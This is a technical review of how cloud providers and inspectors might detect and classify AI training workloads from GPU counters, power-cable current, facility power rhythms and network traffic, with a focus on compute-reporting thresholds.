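The stored context is the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. The formula's estimates were within 3.73% of the measured energy on test workloads that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. But they had to fit the fixed term and the coefficients a, b and c separately for each model and hardware setup, and they used the measured time per token. A provider that doesn't know the customer's model or batch size can't fill in the formula.

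A generated token can use more energy than a training token. A model with 7 billion parameters has 14 GB of weights in 16-bit numbers, and an H100 can read about 3.35 TB per second from memory. With four requests in the batch, each generated token therefore takes at least one millisecond of the chip's time, compared with about an eighth of a millisecond for a token in training at 34% of peak speed. Even if the chip drew half as much power while generating text, the generated token would use about four times as much energy.

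Other measurements also rule out a simple conversion between energy and either tokens or running time. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that batch size alone can change the energy per token several-fold. According to *TokenJoule* (2026), no single average power converts running time into energy across training and inference runs on A100s.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how many hidden operations an inspector could rule out with a perfect power meter. They found that the energy per operation on an A100 varied about 25-fold, from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because of the number format. The values being multiplied changed the energy by a further factor of almost two.

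Kimpson and colleagues then assumed that the inspector could confirm both the declared work and its 16-bit format. In the worst case, the meter still couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in 16-bit operations, and an A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast. It is a cautious upper limit that real workloads may never reach. But in an experiment, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity without using more energy than an honest run of the declared work.

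The limit fell to 5.9% under several further assumptions. One was that the inspector gets the chip's clock speed from a source it trusts, which they say no inspector can do today. Another was that the hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two language-model workloads they had measured.

Total energy is thus weak evidence of what a chip is doing, but the pattern of power over time can still be useful. In the version of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier intended for operation, the first stage separates AI from other work. The second stage separates training from inference using only the shape and rhythm of the readings, without average power or other absolute levels.

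### Current in the power cable

One reading a second is too slow to show the parts of a short training step, but a probe on the GPU's power cable can show them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cable of one H200 and recorded changes in the current about ten million times a second. The study's 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI, including leaving the GPU idle.

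A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update at the end of each step, which inference doesn't have. The forward and backward passes keep the chip's arithmetic units busy, but the update mostly moves data to and from memory, so power dips briefly.

A monitor could use a slower instrument. Accuracy hardly changed when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 39,000 readings per second, which is still far more than NVML provides.

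Every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update, which favored the detector. A training step in a large run can take five seconds or more, so a five-second recording might miss the update. A provider could record for longer, but Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test training with such long steps.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise, which slowed the training by 28–69%. The forest detected at least 99% of three kinds, though it hadn't been trained on them. The fourth was again LoRA mixed with inference, and the forest detected 48–88% of it. They then added a rule that looks for the dip in power, which raised detection to at least 98%. They set the rule so that it raised no false alarms on the ordinary recordings. But they designed it after seeing which disguise got past the forest, so the 98% is weak evidence of how well it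 would detect a disguise that nobody has thought of yet.

Their comparison with the earlier study also misstates Rahman and Tajdari's average accuracy for unseen disguises as 98.2%, which is the overall accuracy. The average for unseen disguises was 92.2%.

### Comparing a chip's work with a declaration

In November 2026, Kimpson tested a method that needs no examples of training. The operator declares what a GPU will run, and the inspector records the current while the GPU runs that work. The inspector then checks whether later readings differ from the recordings.

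Kimpson tested this on one H200 with the same kind of coil and 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating text, all with a single 168-million-parameter model. Kimpson trained an isolation forest, an algorithm that scores how unusual a recording is, only on recordings of this work. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set the score at which the monitor flags a window.

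The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, across five kinds of disguise. Kimpson then ran it continuously on a day of recordings with 188 usable episodes of hidden training, which all used the same kind of disguise and lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The method detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, but the alarm was already on when 47 of them began.

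The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for almost all of that time. It recorded only 28 minutes of declared inference and raised no alarms during them, but by Kimpson's calculation the true false-alarm rate during inference could still be as high as six an hour.

The monitor also depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle, and an inspector would soon notice the problem. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. A silent failure occurred when idling was in the recordings used to set the alarm threshold but not in those the algorithm learned from. The threshold rose so far that the monitor raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes. An operator could cause this on purpose by training while the inspector records the reference.

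Kimpson therefore recommends testing the monitor with work that the inspector knows to be training. The silently failing monitor flagged only 0.17% of the windows from such work, and the working one flagged all of them. A monitor can pass this test by flagging obvious training and still miss training that more closely resembles the declared work.

An alarm means only that the GPU is doing something the operator didn't declare. Tasks unrelated to AI also set it off, as did a run that calculated weight updates and then discarded them. Cloud customers normally don't declare their workloads, and many change what they run from day to day. Even ordinary text generation varied between days, so when Kimpson took the reference from a few minutes on a single day, the method flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days. The method is better suited to a laboratory under inspection, or to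 a customer whose contract requires declarations.

Kimpson also ran Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on the new recordings. The classifier trained on examples of disguised training caught all three hidden training runs, but it also labeled every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. The classifier trained only on ordinary work flagged 2.4% of the prompt reading, but it missed the hardest hidden run completely. Both studies used the same GPU model at the same hosting company, but Kimpson's AI model was much smaller and the measuring equipment used different settings, so the comparison isn't a fair ranking of the methods. The results show that 97% accuracy on one set of recordings may not carry over to another. They also fit the suspicion about Rahman and Tajdari's false positives, that teaching a classifier to detect disguised training can make it mistake ordinary inference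 for training.

### Machines that nobody trusts

Unlike the methods above, the timed puzzles that Monfared and colleagues tested in February 2026 don't need counters or a probe that the observer can trust. Each kind of puzzle stresses a different part of the chip. One kind is a search that many threads run at once, another is a long calculation whose steps must run in order, and a third consists of large matrix multiplications.

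The puzzles ran on T4 and H100 GPUs alongside language models performing inference. The answers came later when a model shared the chip, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

A fourth test checks the chip's memory. The observer stores 60 GB of random data on an H100 and, at random times, asks for a calculation that uses it. If the data is in the server's main memory instead of the GPU's, the answer takes more than 350 milliseconds longer. A model with 72 billion parameters left too little room for the data, so the observer could tell from the delay that something large was on the chip.

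The tests take resources away from whoever is using the GPU. The puzzles run continuously, use extra power and slow down other work. The memory test has almost no effect on power or speed, but it takes up three quarters of a standard H100's memory.

Monfared and colleagues didn't run the puzzles alongside training or report false-positive or false-negative rates. A late answer doesn't identify the task the chip is running, so the method could help check a claim that a chip is idle, but not a claim that it is serving users.

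### What a provider could use now

| Study | What it needs | Largest test | Could a cloud provider use it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU counters, once a second | 8 GPUs | Yes, where it can read the counters |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | A current probe on the GPU | 1 GPU | Not without new sensors |
| Kimpson | A current probe and recordings of declared work | 1 GPU | Not without new sensors and declarations |
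| Monfared and colleagues | Puzzles that run on the GPU | 1 GPU | Partly; it shows that a chip is busy, not that it is training |

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is the only one of the four that providers could use to look for training with equipment they already have. On virtual machines with passthrough, the provider may need the customer to install an agent. Readings from outside the customer's system may include only some of the nine counters, in which case the provider would have to build a new classifier for those.

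The provider would also have to collect readings more often than many do now. DCGM Exporter's default rate would give only one reading in a 30-second window, which is too few to show a rhythm. Before relying on the classifier, a provider should test it on real serving systems with many users, since the published false-positive rate doesn't cover such systems.

Current probes would be most useful to a provider on passthrough machines, because the customer couldn't switch the probes off. But both probe studies used the H200 NVL, a plug-in card with its own power cable. The GPUs in most large training servers sit on a shared board without individual power cables, so the provider would need sensors on the board or in its power supply. Nobody has shown that one probe can separate the activity of several GPUs that share a supply.

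None of the four studies tested a run on thousands of GPUs. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days needs about 38,000 H100s, almost 5,000 times as many GPUs as the largest server in these tests. A large run might be easier to recognize, because thousands of chips would go through the same steps together. But a provider couldn't treat their readings as independent, because the chips all run the same program. If the classifier mislabels the workload on one chip, it will probably mislabel it on most of the others.

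## Can training be detected from the power drawn by a whole data center?

When thousands of chips train one model, they go through the same steps together, so the data center's power use rises and falls with them. The chips draw close to their maximum power while they compute. Their power falls toward the idle level while they combine gradients and wait for the slowest chip, then rises again when they all resume computing.

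In an ordinary data center, such changes largely cancel out, because some servers are busy while others are waiting. If 10,000 chips each vary by 100 watts independently, their total power typically varies by about 10 kilowatts, because the variation in the total grows only with the square root of the number of chips. If the chips vary together, the total varies by a megawatt. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) attributes the fast power swings at training sites to the lack of this cancellation.

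A meter on the building's supply may detect a training rhythm that is barely visible in the power drawn by one chip. Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm changed a single A100's power draw by only about 0.4%, since a chip training alone doesn't have to wait for others.

### Measurements from operators

The swings can damage equipment, so the companies that run large clusters have measured them. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, presents readings from a large training job on racks of H100s. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Some parts of the electricity grid, such as long transmission lines, naturally oscillate at similar rates. In January 2019, a disturbance of about 200 megawatts from an unstable power plant in Florida set off oscillations in the grid,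 and Choukse and colleagues warn that a large training job could cause a bigger disturbance.

*Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) reports power swings of tens of megawatts at Google that came as often as every few seconds and could continue for weeks or months. *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, from Oracle, puts the swings in Oracle's cloud at tens or even hundreds of megawatts. *EasyRider* (2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating.

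In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) published smaller-scale but more detailed measurements. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 to 16 nodes with four H100s each and measured the power ten times a second. The variation in power grew in proportion to the number of nodes, as one would expect if the chips' power draw rises and falls together. But they measured variation over the whole session, so it also includes slower changes such as pauses to test the model.

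Unlike training, inference runs in short bursts separated by quieter periods, according to Vercellino and colleagues. They also cite a study of cloud servers by Patel and colleagues in which training left only about 3% of power capacity unused at peak times, because the servers peaked together. Inference left about 21% unused, even though individual servers also had high peaks.

Industry sources differ on how inference affects power draw. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference "does not create similar electrical patterns", while NVIDIA writes that both training and inference cause large swings. Both can be true if inference load can change quickly but without a regular rhythm shared by thousands of chips. A detector would then have to look for that rhythm, not just for large swings.

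### Following a rhythm that drifts

In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues published a method for finding this rhythm in the power of a whole facility. They simulated all of the facility data because operators don't publish such measurements. In each simulation, one main job accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector had to classify the main job as training or inference.

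The training part of the simulation comes from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). Its main jobs complete 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second. The chips compute for 55–80% of each step, and their power drops by about 30% while they communicate, a cautious assumption compared with the 80% drop in *EasyRider*. The inference part is less certain because Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves from what is known about serving systems and haven't compared it with real measurements.

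The length of a training step changes over time because every step waits for the slowest chip. An overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow a run by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. Over five minutes, the power variation caused by the steps may spread across many frequencies and no longer stand out at any of them, so a simple detector that looks for a strong variation at one fixed frequency could miss it.

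Kimpson and colleagues therefore used the Viterbi algorithm, which sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers also use to follow drifting signals. They divided each five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds. For each piece, they measured how strongly the power varied at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the typical level in that piece. The algorithm then finds the sequence of frequencies, one per piece, with the highest score:

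score = (total strength along the sequence − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of pieces

A training rhythm scores well because it stays strong and its frequency changes slowly. Inference also produces strong variations by chance, but they jump between frequencies, and the penalty for those jumps cancels most of what the variations add to the score.

With a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of simulated inference recordings, the tracker detected at least 96% of simulated training recordings, even at the largest drift. A standard fixed-frequency test detected 98% of training recordings with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The tracker detected all the training recordings with moderate drift.

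A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows and there would be about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from successive windows. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms.

Nearly all attempts to hide training from the tracker failed. The combined test detected at least 87% of runs within a day even against the strongest attempt, which in small-scale experiments required 93% more training compute to reach the same result.

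These results apply to steps of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, the range the tracker searches, and a very large run may have longer steps. For example, a model with one trillion active parameters training on 38,200 H100s at 34% of peak speed would take about 7.5 seconds per step if each step covered 16 million tokens. Such a slow cycle also produces weaker power variations at multiples of its frequency, and the tracker might find one of those, but Kimpson and colleagues didn't test this. An inspector could extend the search to slower cycles by analyzing longer pieces of the recording.

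### What the meter has to record

The meter has to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging each reading over a full second reduced detection to 32%, even with 20 readings per second. If a training step also takes a second, each average covers one complete rise and fall of power, so all the readings are nearly the same.

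Two readings per second were enough partly because the simulated meter did not filter out fast variations. Rhythms faster than one cycle per second showed up in its readings as slower ones, which the tracker could still follow. Many real meters filter out fast variations, and Kimpson and colleagues estimate that a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings per second.

Recording power once a minute, as data centers commonly do, is therefore far too slow. Operators may install faster equipment to protect the grid. Choukse and colleagues recommend monitoring power across the data center and analyzing its frequencies in real time, so that operators can react before a swing causes damage. Operators could use the same equipment, with different software, to look for training.

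Slower meters might still detect checkpoints. Uptime Institute notes that power falls steeply when a large cluster saves its state and rises sharply again tens of seconds later. Saves in the Solar Open training run typically took 18 to 32 seconds, so a reading every few seconds should show the dip. Kimpson and colleagues didn't test a detector for it, however.

### How much computation could a power reading hide?

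Finding the rhythm doesn't show how many operations a run has used. The size of the swing gives only a rough idea of the number of chips. A 28-megawatt swing comes from 50,000 H100s if each chip's power drops by 80% of its 700-watt maximum, or from about 133,000 if it drops by 30%.

Total energy is an imprecise measure too. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues derived their worst case, hidden work equal to 1.16 times an A100's capacity, from two limits:

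- energy limit = (uncertainty in the energy of the declared work + uncertainty in the background energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation
- time limit = time left over by the declared work × the chip's highest rate

The bound is the smaller of the energy limit and the time limit. More declared work raises the energy limit, because its energy use is uncertain, but lowers the time limit. On an A100, the two limits are equal when the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, or about 131 trillion operations per second. Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per 16-bit operation, so the declared work could draw from 144 to 287 watts. Background power adds another 41 watts of uncertainty, so the inspector can't account for about 184 watts in total.

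The hidden operations that use the least energy need about 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts could power 361 trillion of them per second, or 116% of the A100's 16-bit capacity. In their experiment, Kimpson and colleagues hid operations equal to 41% of that capacity, so the maximum for the A100 is between 41% and 116%.

The bound falls as the inspector learns more or makes further assumptions. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

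| Additional knowledge or assumption | Largest possible hidden work, as a share of 16-bit capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in 16-bit arithmetic | 116% |
| The inspector reruns the declared work to measure its energy and knows the chip's clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two measured language-model workloads | 7.1% |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its background power was never at its lowest | 5.9% |

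Rerunning the work helps little without a trusted reading of the clock speed. The bound stays near 100% because a chip uses more energy per operation at the higher voltages that go with higher speeds. Assuming that hidden work also uses 16-bit numbers, as large training runs are likely to do, alone lowers the bound from 116% to 66%.

All of these figures come from single A100s, and Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the chip's own counter. An outside meter would also measure cooling and power supply losses, which would add to the uncertainty. They don't extend the method to a whole facility. Even if the 5.9% limit held for a site with 100,000 A100s, its operator could hide up to 1.4 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, more than the EU's threshold of 10^25.

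### Batteries and power smoothing

Operators are now trying to remove the swings to protect the grid, which also weakens the signal the tracker needs. Google changed its TPU compiler so that the chips' activity varies less within each step. In a test, this cut the swings by nearly 50% and slowed the work by less than 1%. Oracle runs a second program on the same GPUs as the training job. The second program fills the pauses with small matrix multiplications and stops within milliseconds when training resumes.

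NVIDIA's GB200 can smooth its own power draw by keeping it above a set minimum, which can be as high as 90% of the chip's rated power. Choukse and colleagues simulated that setting on their readings from the H100 job and found that it would increase the job's energy use by 10.5%. Swings of up to 20% of rated power could remain, because the chip can also briefly exceed its rating. The cloud provider can control this feature from outside the customer's system, so it can know when the feature is on. Using the feature wears out the hardware. Oracle gives the feature a service life of one to two years, while Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years.

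Energy storage doesn't need to waste power in this way. Capacitors in the rack charge while the chips wait and discharge while the chips compute. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* gives the capacity as 65 joules per GPU. In a test while training a language model, variations in the power a rack drew from the grid were "largely eliminated", and peak demand fell by 30%. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 stores 400 joules per GPU.

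A simple formula shows which rhythms this storage could remove:

energy needed per chip = size of the swing × share of time computing × share of time waiting × length of the step

An H100 whose power draw swings by 560 watts and that computes 70% of the time needs about 118 joules of storage to smooth a one-second step. Storage of 65 joules would only partly smooth that step, while 400 joules would smooth steps of up to 3.4 seconds. Newer chips draw more power, so their storage would cover shorter steps. The 7.5-second step in the earlier example would need about 880 joules per H100, and an 18-second checkpoint would need about 10,000, so capacitors alone can't hide those dips. A larger battery could hide them, as could a chip that keeps drawing power while it waits.

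The tracker can still detect training when the signal is partly smoothed. When Kimpson and colleagues halved the signal in a narrow range around the rhythm, detection fell by at most 2 percentage points. When they removed 90–100% of the signal at 1.0 to 1.2 cycles per second, detection fell to between 45% and 63%. Storage large enough to flatten the load completely would leave no rhythm for the meter to record, but they didn't simulate that case.

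An inspector could respond by putting the meter between the storage and the chips. A meter on the storage itself would also work, since the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. If the storage consists of capacitors inside the racks, however, the inspector would need many meters close to the chips instead of one on the building's supply. This is easier for a cloud provider, which already has instruments inside the racks. In NVIDIA's newest racks, the GPUs continuously monitor how full the capacitors are, and those readings might also show the rhythm of the training steps if the provider can get them quickly enough.

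### Shared meters and looser synchronization

A data center often runs several jobs at once. Suppose a customer trains a model on 1,000 H100s in a data center that draws 100 megawatts. Even if each chip's power drops by 560 watts, the total falls by only about half a percent. Jobs starting and stopping also change the total, though usually more slowly than training steps do.

When Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main run's share of the power to as little as 20%, the tracker still raised an alarm every time. But the rest of the power went to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which have their own rhythms, so the result is weak evidence that the tracker would detect a training run that shares a meter with a large chatbot service. The tracker also can't identify which job produces a rhythm, or rule out a harmless workload that happens to be regular. A provider can narrow down the source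 by measuring each customer's racks separately.

Training may also become less synchronized. Choukse and colleagues encourage developers to overlap computing with communication, which makes the dips in power shallower, or to stagger the work of different groups of chips so that their power swings partly cancel out. They also suggest letting chips continue without waiting for every update. This could remove the shared rhythm altogether, but they note that earlier methods of this kind made models less accurate or slower to train. Kimpson and colleagues left such training out of their tests. A provider might still find it in network records, because the chips have to exchange updates at some point.

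## Can fine-tuning and reinforcement learning be told apart from pre-training and inference?

Most of the classifiers and power detectors that researchers have tested detect only whether a workload is training. A reporting rule for the largest models needs a finer distinction, because a law firm that fine-tunes an existing model on its contracts is also training, while a laboratory that improves its newest model through reinforcement learning may spend most of the time running inference. Heim and colleagues divide AI work into design, pre-training, enhancement (such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) and deployment, and suggest that providers can separate these stages partly by scale.

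### The same step at different scales

Pre-training and full fine-tuning repeat the same four-part step, so a few minutes of readings may look the same for both. They differ mainly in how many steps they take. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the usual rule gives:

- pre-training on 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations
- fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations

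The pre-training run takes 15,000 times as much compute as the fine-tuning run. On 1,000 H100s at 34% of peak speed, pre-training would take 217 days and fine-tuning would take 21 minutes. A provider could use billing records to distinguish these two runs.

Real pre-training runs can be just as conspicuous. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes one that used up to 512 B200 GPUs on Deutsche Telekom's cloud in Munich between March 24 and May 13, 2026. The run took about 253,000 GPU-hours, which is 41% of what 512 GPUs could supply in that time but still more than nearly all fine-tuning jobs need.

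Continued pre-training, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a large body of new text, falls between fine-tuning and pre-training. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models adapted to legal and business documents, describes a run on 200 billion tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that would take 8.4 × 10^22 operations, 200 times as many as the fine-tuning example and a seventy-fifth of the pre-training example. Fine-tuning can also take a lot of computation. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 25,000 GPU-hours for the main phase of continued pre-training and 17,000 for fine-tuning on example answers.

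The size of a run also doesn't show whether the model was new. Pre-training a model with 1 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^20 operations, the same number as the fine-tuning example. Storage records might help, because a fine-tuning job has to load an existing model when it first starts. But a pre-training job that restarts after a failure also loads a saved model, so the provider would need records from the beginning of the project.

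### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only a small set of added weights. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains 67 million weights. A typical LoRA setup adds two thin matrices, each 8,192 by 16. Together they contain 262,000 weights, 0.4% as many as the original matrix.

Training only the added weights weakens several of the signs a provider could look for. If the same ratio held for the whole 70-billion-parameter model, each copy would have about 0.5 GB of gradients to share at every step instead of 140 GB. Checkpoints would shrink too, since the developer needs to save only the added weights. Arithmetic falls much less. The backward pass still carries the error through every layer, but it no longer calculates gradients for the original weights, so the total drops from 6 operations per parameter per token to about 4.

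LoRA's optimizer update is also shorter, which Gargiulo and Kulp give as the reason LoRA mixed with inference was their hardest case. They recorded 170 ordinary examples each of LoRA and full fine-tuning, but their classifier put both in a single "training" class, so the experiment doesn't show whether a provider could tell them apart. LoRA's smaller gradient exchange might reveal the difference on a job that spans several servers, although a provider could mistake it for full training of a much smaller model.

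### How much of reinforcement learning is inference?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a program that checks the answer to a math problem, or another language model. In a common method called GRPO, the developer compares each score with those of the other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

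The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model then generates the next batch of attempts.

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) adds the 2 operations per parameter for generating a token to the 6 for training on it, so generation accounts for a quarter of the total. This assumes that the developer uses every generated token exactly once. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, point out that if all attempts at a task get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the developer skips such attempts, generation takes a larger share:

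generation's share of operations = 2 ÷ (2 + 6 × share of tokens used)

If the developer uses half the tokens, generation's share rises to 40%.

Generation often takes a much larger share of the time. Memory speed limits how fast the model can write, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. The slowest attempts also hold up the next update. In *History Rhymes* (2025), He, Li and colleagues measured models with 32 billion parameters and found that generation took 84–91% of the time when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% when the limit was 32,000 or higher. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) puts the share at 65–72%. Gholipour and colleagues measured only 49% with short answers and 58% with longer ones.

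The share of time spent on generation can also change within one project. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports two stages of reinforcement learning for a 30-billion-parameter model. Generation took 23% of the time in the first stage and 87% in the second, when the model was producing long chains of reasoning. A provider therefore can't use a fixed share to recognize reinforcement learning.

A provider can also misestimate a run's total compute because generation's share of the time differs from its share of the operations. Suppose generation takes 25% of the operations but 85% of the time, and updating the model's weights takes the rest. The chips then work about 17 times as fast while updating as while generating. If they reach 34% of their peak rate during updates, they average about 7% over the whole run. A provider that assumed 34% throughout would overestimate the number of operations fivefold.

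### When both phases share the same machines

Some developers use the same GPUs for generation and updating, so the operator would see the machines alternate between the two. In the second stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, a typical cycle for the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model lasted 462 seconds, of which generation took 373.

During the generation phase, some of the 64 GPUs that He and colleagues measured finished their attempts early and had to wait for the others. The first to finish was idle for about 76% of the phase. A provider might recognize the pattern, in which many GPUs start together, fall idle at different times, and then all work on an update. A chatbot's load depends on when its users send requests, so it would rarely follow such a cycle for days.

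A classifier that judges short windows one at a time could miss this pattern. Generation takes up about four-fifths of the 462-second cycle, so most 30-second windows would contain only generation. A provider that went by the majority of windows would label the job as inference. It would do better to look for training windows that recur every seven or eight minutes.

Nobody seems to have tested how well this works. Rahman and Tajdari don't list reinforcement learning among their 867 training runs. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings cover only prompt processing, not text generation. Their reported accuracies are therefore weak evidence of how either classifier would label a reinforcement learning run.

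### When they run on separate machines

Large reinforcement learning systems often put generation and updating on different GPUs so both can run at once. *OrchestrRL* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the traffic of a 14-billion-parameter model on 72 H800 GPUs, with 32 for updating and 40 for generation. Generation took 1.49 times as long as updating, even though it had more GPUs.

The updating group looked like an ordinary training job, with gradient synchronization between copies of the model and regular traffic between pipeline stages. The generation group looked like inference. Its GPUs communicated almost entirely within small sets that split the model by tensor parallelism. If each set fits in one server, as is usual, the provider's switches would carry very little of this traffic.

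The traffic between the training GPUs and the generation GPUs is more revealing. After an update, the training GPUs send out the new weights, and the generation GPUs send back small messages containing their attempts. At 2 bytes per weight, one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model is 28 GB. A provider with flow records could look for bursts of about this size, always in the same direction, from machines that exchange gradients to machines that don't. Running an ordinary chatbot doesn't require replacing its weights every few minutes. These transfers would indirectly show the weight changes that Heim and colleagues thought providers couldn't observe.

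The bursts may become harder to recognize. Gholipour and colleagues list a system that usually sends only the weights that have changed, fewer than 2% per step, and occasionally sends a full copy. A flow-based tool that examines one minute of traffic, as LLMPrism did in its tests, could also miss a transfer that happens every ten minutes and treat the two groups as separate jobs.

| | Updating machines | Generation machines |
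|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | High | Low, limited by memory |
| Traffic between servers | Regular gradient exchanges | Little, unless the model spans several servers |
| Traffic between the two groups | Send new weights | Receive weights and return attempts |
| Likely label if seen alone | Training | Inference |

The groups can differ in size and hardware. *RLPE* (2026) describes a small run on the cloud service Fireworks AI in which two B200s updated a model, one generated its attempts and two ran another model to help grade them, so only 40% of the GPUs were doing anything that resembles training. *RollArt* (2025) describes a typical division in which updating runs on chips with fast arithmetic, generation on chips with fast memory, and the simulated environments on ordinary processors, so a provider that looked only at the chips with the fastest arithmetic would miss most of the system.

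According to *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026), large jobs increasingly need to combine chips from several clusters. An operator that hosts only the generation cluster would see inference and new weights arriving from outside.

### How much training compute goes to reinforcement learning?

This matters more for a reporting rule if reinforcement learning uses a large share of total compute. The leading laboratories publish little about how they divide their compute, and the figures from smaller projects vary widely. *CantoneseLLM v2* used 1,697 GPU-hours in its second stage of reinforcement learning, compared with 327 for continued pre-training, fine-tuning and preference training combined. The Indic project used 763 for reinforcement learning, about 1.4% of the GPU-hours it lists. Both projects started from existing models,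 so neither total includes the original pre-training.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines how much of a fixed compute budget should go to reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. This suggests the share may keep growing with larger budgets, but the model was thousands of times smaller than those that reporting rules are concerned with. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) recommends that researchers publish their total compute and how much of it went to generation, updating and scoring. The same breakdown from large developers would help regulators.

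Suppose a developer uses 7.5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, just above the former US threshold of 10^26. If a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute goes to generating attempts and the rule counts only model updates, the total falls to 9.75 × 10^25, just below the threshold. The difference between the two totals grows if the developer trains on only some of the attempts.

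A provider could also make a much larger error in the other direction. If generation takes 85% of the time and the provider converts every hour of reinforcement learning at the rate typical of updates, it would estimate 1.5 × 10^26 operations for reinforcement learning alone. To avoid this, it would need to distinguish generation from updates and use a separate rate for each.

### Synthetic data and distillation

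Inference can also produce material for training that starts weeks later. About 67 billion of the 200 billion tokens in *Thomson*'s continued pre-training came from documents that a language model had rewritten. If that model had one trillion active parameters, generating those tokens would take at least 1.3 × 10^23 operations. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on all 200 billion tokens would take 8.4 × 10^22. Most of the operations behind the new model would then look like inference.

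A model's weights don't change while it generates synthetic training data, so there are no weight transfers for a provider to detect. The job may look the same as translating an archive or summarizing millions of documents. The output is too small to stand out, since 67 billion tokens take up only about 270 GB at 4 bytes each. Even if the provider noticed a later training job reading the file, it couldn't tell from the metadata how the customer had produced the text.

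In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The student may train on text the teacher wrote earlier, which is a form of synthetic data. Alternatively, the teacher can process the same text as the student and supply its probabilities for each next word. If the teacher has one trillion parameters and the student has 70 billion, the teacher performs 2 × 10^12 operations per token and the student 4.2 × 10^11. About 83% of the training job's operations are then inference.

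EU rules count the compute used to generate synthetic data toward a model's training compute. For distilled models, they also count the original model's training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A rule that left out synthetic data would miss a growing part of the work that goes into a model, although there are practical arguments for leaving it out, because developers may discard much of what they generate and use the rest for several models.

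### What a provider can determine on its own

| Distinction | What a provider would need |
|---|---|
| Large pre-training run or ordinary fine-tuning | Bills and telemetry, because the scale differs so much |
| Small pre-training run or large fine-tuning job | The customer's declaration, or storage records from the start of the project |
| LoRA or full fine-tuning | Possibly telemetry, but nobody has tested this |
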